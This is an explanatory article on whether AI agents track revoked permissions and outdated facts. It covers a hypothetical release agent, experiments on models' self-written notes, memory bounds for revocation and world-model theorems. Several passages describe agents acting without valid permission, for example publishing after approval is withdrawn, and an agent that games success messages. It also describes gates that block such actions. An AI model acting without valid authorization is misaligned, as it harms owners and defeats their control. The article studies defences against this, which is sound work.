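# Do AI agents learn to represent revoked permissions and outdated information without built-in support?

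## What does it mean for an agent to represent a revoked permission or an outdated fact?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It reads messages, calls tools, edits files or publishes software, sometimes over days or weeks. During that time, owners withdraw permissions, and facts the agent read earlier stop being true. An agent that misses such a change can do damage while appearing to work normally, because the action often still succeeds. Researchers disagree about whether a model learns to keep track of these changes from training alone, partly because "keeping track" can mean several different things. A small example helps to separate these meanings.

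### A release agent on Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a company uses an agent to publish its software. On Monday the release manager tells the agent that it may publish to production, meaning the servers that customers use, and the build system reports that the current version is 7. On Tuesday at nine the manager withdraws the approval. At ten the build system reports that the current version is 8. At eleven a colleague forwards Monday's checklist, which still includes the line "version 7, approved for production", and asks the agent to go ahead.

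The first of three hypothetical agents in this position keeps a status sheet with two entries. On Monday the entries are "publishing: allowed" and "version: 7". On Tuesday the agent overwrites both. At eleven it checks the sheet and declines to publish.

The second has no sheet, only the full log of messages. Whenever someone asks for something, it reads the log from the beginning and works out the answer. It finds an approval, then a withdrawal, then a forwarded checklist that gives no new approval, so it also declines.

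The third acts on the most recent line that mentions publishing. At eleven that line is the old checklist, so it publishes version 7. Half an hour earlier it would have declined, but only because the most recent such line was then the withdrawal.

On Monday all three publish version 7 and no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. The first two still agree on Tuesday. They come apart later, when the log grows too long for the model to read at once and the surrounding program cuts off the oldest part. If the withdrawal goes and the checklist stays, the second agent has lost what it needed, while the first still has its sheet. (Whether one word per permission is enough for the sheet is a separate question, with a formal answer.)

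Real systems face similar cases. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a deployment whose only approval disappears while the software, its destination and its specification stay the same. A version check passes, and the service delivers the software against the owner's wishes. In another of the paper's examples, approval 3 applies to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for the new version and then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. If a system checks separately that a live approval exists and that the version information is current, both checks pass, although no live approval covers version 8. The release agent has the same problem even if the manager never withdraws anything, because Monday's approval may have covered only version 7.

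### The terms

An agent's policy is the learned rule by which it turns what it has seen so far into its next action. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, write it for a chat agent as

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t),$$

which says that the reply $y_t$ comes from a probability distribution that depends on the earlier visible history $H_{t-1}$ and the new input $x_t$, and on nothing else. The three release agents have three different policies that agree on Monday's history. Security engineers also use "policy" for the access rules that an owner sets; "permission rules" is a safer name for those.

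Revocation is the withdrawal of a previously valid permission. Publishing on Tuesday afternoon would be an unauthorized effect, meaning a lasting change that the agent makes without a permission valid at the time. Monday's publication was authorized and remains so after the revocation.

Supersession is the replacement of a fact by a newer value, after which the old value is true only of the past. If a new version replaces version 7 on Tuesday, "the current version is 7" becomes false, but it remains true that version 7 was current on Monday. An agent should not simply delete the old value, because anyone investigating Monday's release will need it. Information is fresh if it still matches the world when it is used, and stale if it does not, even if the agent remembers it perfectly.

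News of a change may also arrive indirectly. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but a commuting plan based on the first would now be bad. They treat memory as tracking a hidden state, the user's actual circumstances, of which each message gives only partial evidence.

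### Where the status can live

An agent can keep a record of what is currently allowed or true in several places, which differ in what they retain from one turn to the next.

| Place | In the release example | Between turns |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned parameters) | A general habit of treating a withdrawal as cancelling an approval | Stay the same in ordinary use |
| Activations (the numbers the model computes while reading) | Whatever the model works out as it reads Tuesday's log | Vanish, unless the provider caches them or the model recomputes them from the same text |
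| Visible transcript | The messages themselves | Lasts if the program sends it again |
| Self-written notes | "Publishing: withdrawn, Tuesday 9:00" | Last if the program stores them and hands them back |
| Outside database | The company's own approval system | Lasts whatever the agent does |

How an agent's information can be corrected depends on where it is stored. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an engineer can delete a row from a database but cannot delete a single fact from a matrix of weights. Corrections are easy to add to the transcript, but models often overlook material in the middle of a long one. If the agent keeps stored notes, it can rely on a months-old summary instead of newer evidence because its search ranks the summary higher.

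By default, less carries over between requests than a user of a chat product might expect. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the developer either sends the earlier messages again or uses a stored conversation object that holds messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Baldelli and colleagues reported in January 2026 that standard chat interfaces discard the private reasoning a model writes before it answers, so a model hosting a game of Hangman could pick a secret word and have no record of it one turn later. That is no longer true in general. OpenAI now offers persisted reasoning on models that support it, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers send the model's encrypted reasoning back with each exchange. The same page describes compaction, which summarises older turns and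 keeps the most recent ones word for word. After compaction, a permission withdrawn on Tuesday might be recorded on Wednesday only as one clause in a summary, or the withdrawal might be missing.

The hardest case is an agent with bounded memory, which must rely on its own notes of limited size because it never sees the full history again.

Architectural support is anything that engineers build around or into the model to track status for it, such as status fields, validity dates, version checks or a gate before actions. The first release agent's sheet is architectural support if a program updates it from the approval system, and in that case the agent's good behaviour on Tuesday is weak evidence about what the model has learned. If the model decides what to write there and when to change it, the sheet consists of self-written notes. Santos-Grueiro proposes an external check on the approval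 at the instant the change becomes permanent. *ChronoState* (2026) instead builds support into a language model, feeding it elapsed time through a hidden channel rather than through words in the prompt, so that the model can decide whether old state is still usable.

### Three failures that look the same from outside

Suppose the agent publishes on Tuesday, after its permission was withdrawn. It may never have received news of the withdrawal, it may have received the news but not kept it, or it may have had the news in its notes but not acted on it. A log of its actions would show the same event in all three cases.

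Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, built tests that distinguish between these. Their artificial episodes contain chains of permissions that one party passes to another, followed by a revocation and a question about who may still act. The episodes come in matched pairs with different histories and opposite correct answers. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly, so a model that always answers "deny" scores zero.

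For the first failure, GPT-5.6 received either the full history or an extract of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). It got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history and none with the extract. The extracts were identical within every pair, so they contained nothing to indicate which answer was correct, and poor reasoning does not explain the score of zero.

For the second, two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, received events in eight batches and could carry forward only their own notes, up to 1,024 tokens. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 61. When Choi and colleagues replaced the notes with an exact record of the permissions, the scores rose to 94 and 88. The exact record would always have fit within the token limit, so lack of space does not explain the gap. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the models were told that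 the notes might have omissions but that the exact record was complete.

Detecting the third failure requires judging the notes separately from the answers. The experimenters ran the notes through a rule-following program that applied several possible later revocations and computed who was still authorized. For permissions that expire, the program passed all these checks with Gemma's notes in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma's own answers were right in only 15 of those 30. Chao and colleagues found a similar gap in assistants with long conversation histories, which often retrieve the newer information and then give advice that ignores it.

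### Changes nobody announces

A silent change is one the agent isn't told about, though it may be able to discover it by checking. If the manager withdraws the approval in a system that the agent has not looked at since Monday, the agent's history is the same as if the approval still stood. A policy depends only on the history, so it gives the same probabilities of acting in both cases. Choi and colleagues note that if the two cases are equally likely and have opposite right answers, the expected accuracy is one half. A larger model does no better, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

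An agent can represent the age of its information. "I read this approval on Monday at nine, it is now Tuesday at eleven, and approvals can change" is true whether or not the approval has been revoked, and it gives the agent a reason to check again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents judge when to check again, using conversations that vary how much time passes before the last question. An agent can err by trusting an old stock price or by looking up the radius of the Earth a second time. To judge well, it also needs to know how much time has passed. Without time stamps in the conversation, the models tested matched human preferences about when to check again at roughly the rate of random guessing.

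Checking again helps only if the answer stays true until the agent acts on it. The manager can withdraw the approval after the agent checks but before publication, so avoiding an unapproved publication requires a check at the moment of publication.

### How anyone could tell

For this dispute, an explicit representation is a part of the agent's activations or self-written notes that encodes the current status of a fact or permission. An observer must be able to read it, and altering it must change the agent's behaviour. The first release agent's sheet qualifies if changing "withdrawn" to "allowed" makes the agent publish, but not if the agent fills in the sheet and never consults it. The second agent has no standing record, but its activations may well encode "withdrawn" while it works out an answer.

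Good behaviour alone cannot establish that an agent represents a revoked permission or an outdated fact. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of Maha, whose partner asks her to collect the children from school while she is driving home along a familiar route. She arrives home with them, but she may have used a map, tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead past the school. Nor does failure show that a representation is missing, since someone with an inaccurate map gets lost. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, accounts for such errors. To the usual two conditions, that an internal pattern carries information about a property and that the system uses that information, Harding adds that the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A sheet that still reads "allowed" on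 Tuesday, after the permission has been revoked, is still a representation, and its being out of date explains the mistake of anyone who relies on it.

An observer can read an agent's notes directly. Researchers study its activations with two kinds of experiment, one of which gives much stronger evidence than the other.

The weaker is the linear probe, a classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For the release agent, they would collect many transcripts, label each "permission live" or "permission withdrawn", record the activations at some point in each, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the sum also predicts the labels of new transcripts, the activations contain that information. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute an answer that the model itself never does.

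Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used probes to test almost exactly the difference between the first two release agents. Their models read a story in which objects go into and out of seven boxes, followed by a question about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, just before the answer, probes detected whether an object was in that box with close to 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 for guessing. Probes for each object's location, regardless of the question, stayed below 30 percent, compared with about 12 for guessing. The model seems to gather the relevant information when the question comes, like the agent that rereads its log. But a failed probe is only modest evidence that the information is missing, since a different probe might find it.

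A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes this point about standard probing in general, and *Amnesic Probing* (2020) supports it with experiments that erase a property from a model's activations and measure the effect on its predictions. In these experiments, how well a probe could read the property did not show whether the model relied on it.

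Such an erasure is one form of intervention, an experiment in which researchers alter an internal signal and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of changing a model's internal marking of the word "these" from plural to singular and seeing whether "apple" becomes a more likely next word than "apples". The best-known result concerns Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Yetman recounts that a linear probe could read from its activations which squares were empty and which player held the others. When experimenters flipped a single piece in that internal board without changing the list of moves, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

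The matching experiment on the release agent would keep Tuesday's transcript the same, shift the activations from "withdrawn" towards "live", and test whether the agent publishes. It should also check that the agent's answer about the version number stays the same, because an edit that changed unrelated answers too would be weak evidence about the permission.

### The three positions

One view is that training at larger scale will by itself produce agents that keep permissions and facts current. Another is that general training isn't enough, and developers also have to train agents specifically on withdrawals, updates and the passage of time. A third is that, however capable the model becomes, the surrounding system must keep an explicit record of the current status outside the model and check it before the agent acts.

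## How much must an agent remember to handle revocation correctly?

The first release agent's status sheet has one word for each permission, which is enough if the same person grants and revokes it. One word may not be enough once people can pass permissions on to each other, because the effect of a revocation then depends on who granted what to whom.

Choi and colleagues show this with two invented worlds. In both, an administrator allows a manager to post messages in a channel and to pass that permission on, and the manager passes it to an agent. The agent is then granted the same permission a second time, by the manager again in world A and directly by the administrator in world B. After a quiet period, the administrator revokes the manager's permission, and the agent asks to post a message.

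When the manager's permission is revoked, the agent should lose access in world A, because both of its grants came through the manager. In world B it should keep access, because the administrator's direct grant survives. But the same people had access in both worlds just before the revocation, so a status sheet would contain "manager: allowed, agent: allowed" in each. An agent that had kept only that sheet would have no basis for answering differently in the two worlds.

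### The same problem in databases

To support revocation, an early database system had to record who granted each permission. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes the access rules of IBM's System R, where a table's creator could let other users read or change it and pass those privileges on. Without revocation, the system needed at most two rows for each user and table, one for privileges the user could pass on and one for the rest. Revocation raised that maximum to two rows for each combination of user, table and grantor.

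A user who lost one grant kept the privilege if an independent grant still supported it. If X grants a privilege to Y and Y grants it back, the grant from Y is not independent, because Y got the privilege from X. Griffiths and Wade dealt with such loops by recording when each user made each grant. A grant survives only if the user who made it still holds a grant received earlier. Suppose B gives X delete rights at time 20, X passes them to Y at time 25, and C also gives them to X at time 30. If B then revokes, X keeps the rights through C, but Y loses them because X's remaining grant came after time 25.

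Choi and colleagues use a simpler rule for their theory, under which Y would keep the right as long as any chain of grants still led to Y. So how much an agent must remember depends on the permission rules, and under IBM's rule it would include the order of events. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has its own rule. An attempt to revoke a privilege that its holder has passed on fails unless the command includes CASCADE, which also removes the dependent privileges.

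### When two histories can share one memory

Formally, the question is which histories an agent can treat as the same and still handle revocation correctly. In the model of Choi and colleagues, one owner always has the permission, and anyone else has it exactly when a chain of grants leads from the owner to them. The three operations are granting, revoking and using the permission. Each is valid only if the person performing it has the permission at that moment, and people can revoke only grants they made themselves.

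Let $h$ be the history so far and $z$ a possible sequence of future operations. The residual authorization state after $h$ is the set of futures that would be valid from there:

$$\rho(h) = \{\, z : \text{every operation in } h \text{ followed by } z \text{ is valid} \,\}.$$

Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if $\rho(h) = \rho(h')$, that is, if every future sequence of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. Worlds A and B are not equivalent just before the revocation, because the sequence "administrator revokes the manager's grant, agent posts" is valid in B but invalid in A.

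This is an application of Myhill–Nerode equivalence, a tool from formal language theory that dates from the late 1950s. It gives the smallest number of internal states a machine needs to read a sequence one symbol at a time and determine whether it is acceptable. For example, a machine that checks whether it has seen an even number of ones needs two states, because all strings with an even count can be treated alike from then on, and so can all strings with an odd count.

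Two permission histories are equivalent if the same futures are valid after both. If a monitor, meaning a program that follows the events and judges each operation, has the same memory contents after two histories that are not equivalent, it will process every future identically in both cases. Some future is valid after only one of them, so the monitor must be wrong in one case. A monitor that remembers only which equivalence class its history belongs to never makes a mistake. The minimum number of memory states is therefore exactly the number of classes, and making random choices does not reduce it for a monitor that must never err. Choi and colleagues present this argument as standard theory, and their own contribution is to count the classes.

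### Grants that make no difference until later

To see how much can hide behind identical access, line up the $N$ people other than the owner. The owner grants the permission to the first person, the first grants it to the second, and so on to the end. Everyone can now reach everyone further down the line through a chain of grants. Next, add shortcuts, which are grants that skip at least one person. A shortcut doesn't change who has access, and it doesn't change who can reach whom either. There are

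$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

possible shortcuts, and each may be present or absent.

With three people, the possible shortcuts run from the owner to the second person, from the owner to the third, and from the first to the third, which makes eight different sets of grants. A complete table of who can reach whom is the same for all eight, but an exact monitor needs a separate state for each. If the owner and the second person revoke anything they granted to the third, the third person's next attempt to use the permission is valid only if the first person granted it to them. A similar sequence of revocations tests for each of the other shortcuts.

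With ten people there are 45 shortcuts and about 35 trillion possible states. Recording the actual state takes only 45 bits, one for each shortcut.

### From N bits to N squared

The line of people is a special case that holds reachability fixed. Counting every possible set of grants gives the full memory requirement, which depends heavily on whether and how permissions can be revoked. The table shows the number of states for a single permission, excluding one that the formal model uses for histories containing an invalid operation.

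| Permission rule | 1 person | 2 people | 3 people | Bits as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revocation | 2 | 4 | 8 | $N$ |
| Revocation; dependent grants stay on file and can revive | 2 | 16 | 512 | $N^2$ |
| Revocation; dependent grants disappear | 2 | 11 | 332 | about $N^2$ |
| Revocation; one grantor per person | 2 | 6 | 29 | order of $N \log N$ |

Without revocation, nobody loses access, so one bit per person is enough to record who has it. When permissions can be revoked, the monitor may need one bit for each possible grant. Each of the $N$ people could receive the permission from the owner or from any of the other $N-1$ people, so there are $N^2$ possible grants.

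Limiting the number of grantors saves memory. If each person may have at most $\Delta$ grantors at a time and dependent grants disappear, the memory required grows in proportion to $N\Delta\log_2(eN/\Delta)$. With one grantor each, a hundred people need roughly 660 bits for each permission instead of 10,000. But allowing only one grantor rules out backups. In world B, the agent has grants from both the manager and the administrator, and can lose either without losing access. A system that recorded only one of them would sometimes wrongly deny the agent access.

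These amounts are small. Ten thousand bits is a little over a kilobyte, and few organisations have grants between every possible pair of members. The result matters for agents because of the kind of information they have to keep. A natural summary of a long log would list who currently has access and leave out grants that look redundant, but those grants can determine who still has access after a later revocation.

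The bounds apply to exact monitoring under these rules. They don't cover groups, expiry dates or separate rights to use and to grant a permission. They also don't describe a language model's activations or how much text it can read, and an agent that rereads the complete log needs no compact state.

The count also leaves out work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a remote worker supported by two separate authorities. A task under the first authority puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. A controller then cancels the task and revokes its credential, and the local process exits, but the queued message can still turn the reservation into a lasting effect. Shutting down the worker would also be wrong, because the second authority still supports it. The system must therefore keep track of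 which authority each pending job relies on. In Zhu and Wang's scripted tests, the late effect went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority. Runs that also placed a barrier at the service carrying out the effect stopped it.

### What forgetting half of it costs

An agent might not need to be right every time, so Choi and colleagues also ask how often it must go wrong if it keeps too little. Suppose there are $m$ optional grants, each present or absent with equal probability and independently of the others. The agent retains at most $b$ bits of information about them. Only then does someone choose one grant at random and pose a question whose answer depends on it. For $b$ up to $m$, the average error rate satisfies

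$$\Pr(\text{error}) \ge h^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{b}{m}\right), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $h$ measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, and the inverse takes the value between 0 and ½. An agent that keeps half the information has $b/m = ½$, and $h(p) = ½$ at $p \approx 0.11$. It must therefore get at least about 11 percent of such questions wrong. Simply storing half the grants and guessing about the rest would give 25 percent errors. A cleverer encoding can improve on that, but no encoding can get below 11. At nine tenths of the information the minimum falls to about 1.3 percent.

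More computation after the information has gone does not lower the bound. Longer reasoning, second thoughts and repeated attempts all work from the same retained bits. The model's weights don't help either, because training fixed them before this particular set of grants existed. They can hold the rules for handling grants, but not the fact that the administrator made one to this agent last week. A larger model may make better use of what it retained, and it may choose better what to retain. To recover a lost grant, though, it has to reread the log or query the approval system. (Whether a transformer can work out the answer even with everything in front of it is a question about its computational limits.)

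The theorem's bound is on information, not tokens. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to about 16.6 bits, so 256 tokens could in principle carry more than 4,000 bits. When an agent fails with a 256-token summary, the summary's length alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent has reached the bound, and one has to examine what the summary contains.

### Full histories and short extracts

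Choi and colleagues test models on matched pairs like worlds A and B. A model that guesses each answer independently gets both right in a quarter of pairs on average. The episodes are synthetic, and most comparisons use 16 or 32 pairs per condition. Within a test, the pairs are built from a few fixed templates with different names and permissions. The differences between conditions are more informative than the rates.

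With the full history, GPT-5.6 gave 62 correct answers out of 64 and got both answers right in 30 of the 32 pairs. Both mistakes were refusals of permitted requests. With the 256-token extracts, which were identical within each pair, it gave 32 correct answers out of 64, the same rate as guessing. A fixed program made the extracts, so this result doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would summarise a history itself.

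Extra reasoning did not help with such extracts. In an earlier test on eight pairs, GPT-5.6 scored zero with reasoning on or off. Qwen3.6 used nearly 60,000 reasoning tokens over 32 pairs and also got none right.

Having the whole history is not always enough. Four open-weight models (Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and two from Mistral) read complete event logs in ordinary language and had to give their decision immediately in a fixed format. Each got between zero and three of 128 pairs right, although many of Gemma's failures were badly formatted replies. In another test, the models received the history in a structured notation and could write out an analysis before answering. Qwen and Gemma solved all 32 pairs, and the two Mistral models solved 30 and 10. The tests used different episodes as well as different formats, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the written analysis. They do show that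 the second release agent, which rereads its log every time, depends on being able to work through what it reads.

### Notes the models wrote themselves

One bounded-memory test used an easier case, in which the relevant permissions stayed in force throughout and never had to be removed from the notes. With a 1,024-token limit, three of the four models kept notes that contained enough information to determine the answer to the final question in all 32 pairs. With a 128-token limit, no model did so in any pair. With a 256-token limit, the same three models succeeded in 32 pairs when they had one permission to track, but in only three or four when they had eight.

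Updating proved harder. In a second test, administrators revoked grants and issued replacements. An exact record would always have fitted into the notes, but at most one pair in 128 met the experimenters' strict standard. That standard exaggerates how much the models lost, because it rejected notes for formatting faults and for containing expired grants, even harmless ones. On a more lenient count that skipped faulty entries, Gemma's notes were good enough in 64 pairs, Qwen's in 12, one Mistral model's in three and the other's in none.

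The most informative test compared Qwen's and Gemma's own notes with an exact record. Each episode had 64 events and four permissions. One of the agent's alternative grants ended because someone revoked it directly, someone revoked another grant it depended on, or it expired. In half the pairs the surviving grant was the older one, so keeping only the latest grant would fail there. The table gives the number of correct pairs out of 32. The last column gives the number of pairs in which both sets of notes passed the replay test, which tried a later revocation of each of the four permissions.

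| Model and earlier change | Own notes | Full history | Exact record | Notes pass replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direct revocation | 24 | 29 | 32 | 15 |
| Qwen, loss of a supporting grant | 19 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Qwen, expiry | 14 | 31 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma, direct revocation | 28 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemma, loss of a supporting grant | 18 | 28 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemma, expiry | 15 | 31 | 29 | 30 |

Gemma handled direct revocation as well with its notes as with the exact record. In the other five rows, the exact record had an advantage that is unlikely to be due to chance.

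The two models have similar totals with their own notes but seem to fail at different points. Qwen's notes passed the replay test in 34 pairs, and it answered 33 of those correctly, so it failed mostly at keeping the notes. Gemma's notes passed in 58 pairs, but it answered only 40 of those correctly. Qwen sometimes answered correctly from notes that failed, because the replay test covers all four permissions and the model has to answer about only one.

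The weakness in using notes is clearest with expiry, where Gemma answered only half of the passing pairs correctly. The notes in these pairs included expired grants with correct end dates, so a careful reader could have worked out the answer. Gemma solved 31 of 32 pairs from the full history, which also contained expired grants, so it can evidently handle them in some circumstances. It may have read its notes as a list of grants still in force, but the experiment can't confirm this, partly because only the notes came with a warning that they might be incomplete.

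The zero for Gemma in the fifth row should also be read with caution, because the notes still contained much of the necessary information. The program could not rebuild the permissions when it read the notes strictly, for instance where they kept a grant but omitted the one it depended on. When it skipped the entries it couldn't place, the rest gave the right result on all four checks in 31 of 32 pairs.

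### Supplying the answer or blocking the action

A model with poor notes can still decide correctly if a trusted system gives it the current answer. With only the short extract, the four downloadable models got zero, zero, zero and two pairs right out of 16. When they also received an up-to-date decision from the permission record, they got 16, 16, 16 and 15. When a dummy lookup returned answers unrelated to the record, all four got zero pairs right. The improvement therefore came from the correct decision, which the models only had to follow.

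Agents also have to choose to look up the decision. In one test where Qwen could do so, it solved all 32 pairs with reasoning off but only 12 with reasoning on, because it often skipped the lookup. It used the lookup in 24 of 64 episodes and was right every time, but in the other 40 it acted on the extract alone. A later version of the test made Qwen decide first, as a separate step, whether to look something up. It chose to do so in 58 of 64 episodes and solved 29 pairs, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on the set-up.

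The last arrangement checks the model's decisions without changing them. A gate compares each proposed action with the exact permission record and allows only what the record supports. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen on 128 episodes without a gate and another 128 with one. In each run, the model attempted eight actions for which it had no valid permission. All eight took effect without the gate, and none did with it. The gate didn't improve Qwen's decisions, and the model got no pairs right in either run. This kind of gate also can't carry out a permitted action that the model wrongly declined to attempt.

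The gate needs the same information that the agent lacked. If its record held only one word per permission, it could not distinguish world A from world B after the manager's permission ended. Moving the record out of the model only changes which component must store the administrator's direct grant.

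## Why might training alone produce such a representation, and why might it not?

The memory bounds establish what information an agent must keep, but not whether training would lead a model to keep it. The mathematics of acting on incomplete information provides the main reason to expect that it would.

### An old approval and the cost of checking

Researchers often describe an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world has a hidden state, such as whether the manager's approval still stands. The agent's actions can change this state, and each observation gives only partial evidence about it. The agent's belief state is the probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given everything it has seen and done. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

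$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Here $T$ is the chance that the state moves from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the chance of the observation in the new state. The sum accounts for possible unseen changes, and the factor in front of it adjusts for the new evidence.

An agent can act optimally using only its belief state, without the full history. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proves this by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, there is no reward to gain. With one more step, the immediate reward and the next belief depend on the history only through the current belief, so the rest of the history adds nothing. Anything close to a belief state should therefore help an agent trained to maximise reward.

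Suppose that approvals lapse at a rate of 0.02 per hour and that nobody announces it. The chance that an approval has lapsed $t$ hours after the agent last confirmed it is $1 - e^{-0.02t}$. Suppose also that publishing without approval is worse than not publishing by 100 units, and that a check costs 5 and always gives the right answer. If the job is worth doing at all, checking first pays when

$$100\,(1 - e^{-0.02t}) > 5, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad t > \frac{-\ln 0.95}{0.02} \approx 2.6 \text{ hours}.$$

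At eleven on Tuesday, the release agent's approval is 26 hours old. If the agent has heard nothing since, the chance that the approval has lapsed is about 41 percent, so publishing without checking has an expected loss of about 41, compared with 5 for checking. If the agent then reads a message that is three times as likely after a lapse as before one, the chance of a lapse rises to about 67 percent.

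An agent that behaves this way must represent elapsed time in some form, but not necessarily the whole probability. In this example, a single bit recording whether the approval is more than 2.6 hours old would be enough. The agent needs more than that if the penalty for a mistake varies between tasks. It should check after 15 minutes when the penalty is 1,000, and after about 14 hours when it is 20. To get all of these cases right, it has to distinguish ages that the single bit would group together.

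Language-model agents often store something cruder. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for recording firm conclusions from noisy observations, which loses the uncertainty. The entry "publishing: allowed" has this problem, and it also has no date, so the agent can't even apply the 2.6-hour rule.

### Does good performance require a world model?

A belief state is enough for optimal action, but that doesn't mean every capable agent has one. Several recent theorems are attempts to prove this stronger claim by starting from an agent's performance and inferring what it must represent.

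One of the first such theorems is in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). It concerns an agent that keeps making near-optimal decisions after outside changes to its environment, such as someone fixing a variable or adding noise to it. If the agent copes with a large enough set of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The theorem requires a suitable decision rule for each change, as if the agent knew which change had occurred, so it has little bearing on changes the agent isn't told about. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its payoff. That assumption could hold for an agent that only judges whether a request is authorized, but not for one that publishes software and has to deal with the consequences.

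Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop that second assumption. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. One is that a certain action leads to a certain outcome at most $k$ times in a series of attempts, and the other is that it does so more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the agent changes its choice reveals roughly how likely the outcome is. Suppose the agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, and its success rate is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then an observer can estimate each transition probability $P$ from its choices with an error of at most

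$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

This guarantee is weak for rare events. If an approval has about a 0.02 chance of lapsing in a given hour, the error bound for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ that can handle 101 sub-goals is 0.021. That is larger than the probability, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that treats approvals as permanent. The agent would have to handle goals with about 11,000 sub-goals to bring the bound down to a tenth of the probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not have to learn low-probability transitions. They also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not learn a world model at all.

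Even where the guarantee is strong, it concerns how often approvals lapse, not whether a particular approval still stands. The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the complete state of a world with fixed rules at every step, so the agent can see whether the approval stands. An observer can use the agent's choices to recover a model of how often approvals lapse, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan. It therefore doesn't establish an explicit representation in the sense needed here.

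Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act at random and see only part of the state. The extension depends on whether a goal is about the hidden state, such as "publish only while the approval stands", or about an observation, such as "receive a message that publication succeeded". An agent might achieve the second goal without tracking the approval, and Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent for goals of this kind need not know the underlying world. If developers reward the release agent for success messages, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to learn about revocation.

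The result closest to the dispute concerns memory directly. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets about what will happen next. As with the permission monitor, an agent with the same memory after both must bet badly in at least one. Nayebi measures the damage as regret, the shortfall from the best possible success rate as a fraction of that rate, and proves that the average satisfies

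$$\text{regret} \ge \frac{q}{2} \cdot \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of tests in which the memory merges two such histories, and $\gamma$ measures how far the chance of the event is from one half on each side.

For example, Tuesday's log and an otherwise identical log without the withdrawal both end with the forwarded checklist. The bet is on whether the approval system would accept the publication. The right answers for the two logs are opposite, each with 95 percent confidence, so $\gamma = 0.45$. If every test were like this, an agent that merged the two histories would have a regret of at least 47 percent. If only one test in a hundred were like this, its minimum regret would be about half a percent. An agent can therefore perform very well on average and still forget withdrawals if the tests rarely involve them.

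Nayebi also shows that bets at even odds can't generally reveal an agent's probabilities, because they show only which outcome it considers more likely. Bets at many odds reveal the probabilities for the same reason that varied stakes force the release agent to track the age of its approval more finely.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent keeps a standing record of permissions. "Memory" in the theorem can be any function of the history, including the complete transcript, so the second release agent meets the requirement by rereading its log.

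### What small networks have learned without instruction

Experiments with small networks show that training can produce such representations without built-in support. The evidence is strongest when the network needs the information often and its training score depends on it.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five types of recurrent network by reinforcement learning. A recurrent network reads one observation at a time and can't reread earlier ones, so its hidden state must carry anything it remembers. In one task, the agent's first observation indicated which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. As training progressed, the hidden states contained more information about the correct belief. In a corridor of length 50, the best networks' hidden states contained about 6.5 of a possible 6.7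 bits of this information, and no network with fewer than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

The correct turn stayed the same throughout each episode, so this task tested whether a network could retain a fact, not revise one. A second task, in which the agent moved across a mountain with only noisy readings of its altitude, is closer to supersession because the agent had to keep updating its belief about its position. Networks with more information about the belief again tended to earn more reward. These results are correlations, however, and Lambrechts and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to see whether the agents' behaviour changed.

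They also added variables that had no bearing on the reward, and information about these variables declined during training. This supports the view that reward leads networks to keep the information they need, but it also suggests that networks will lose information if nothing in their training depends on it.

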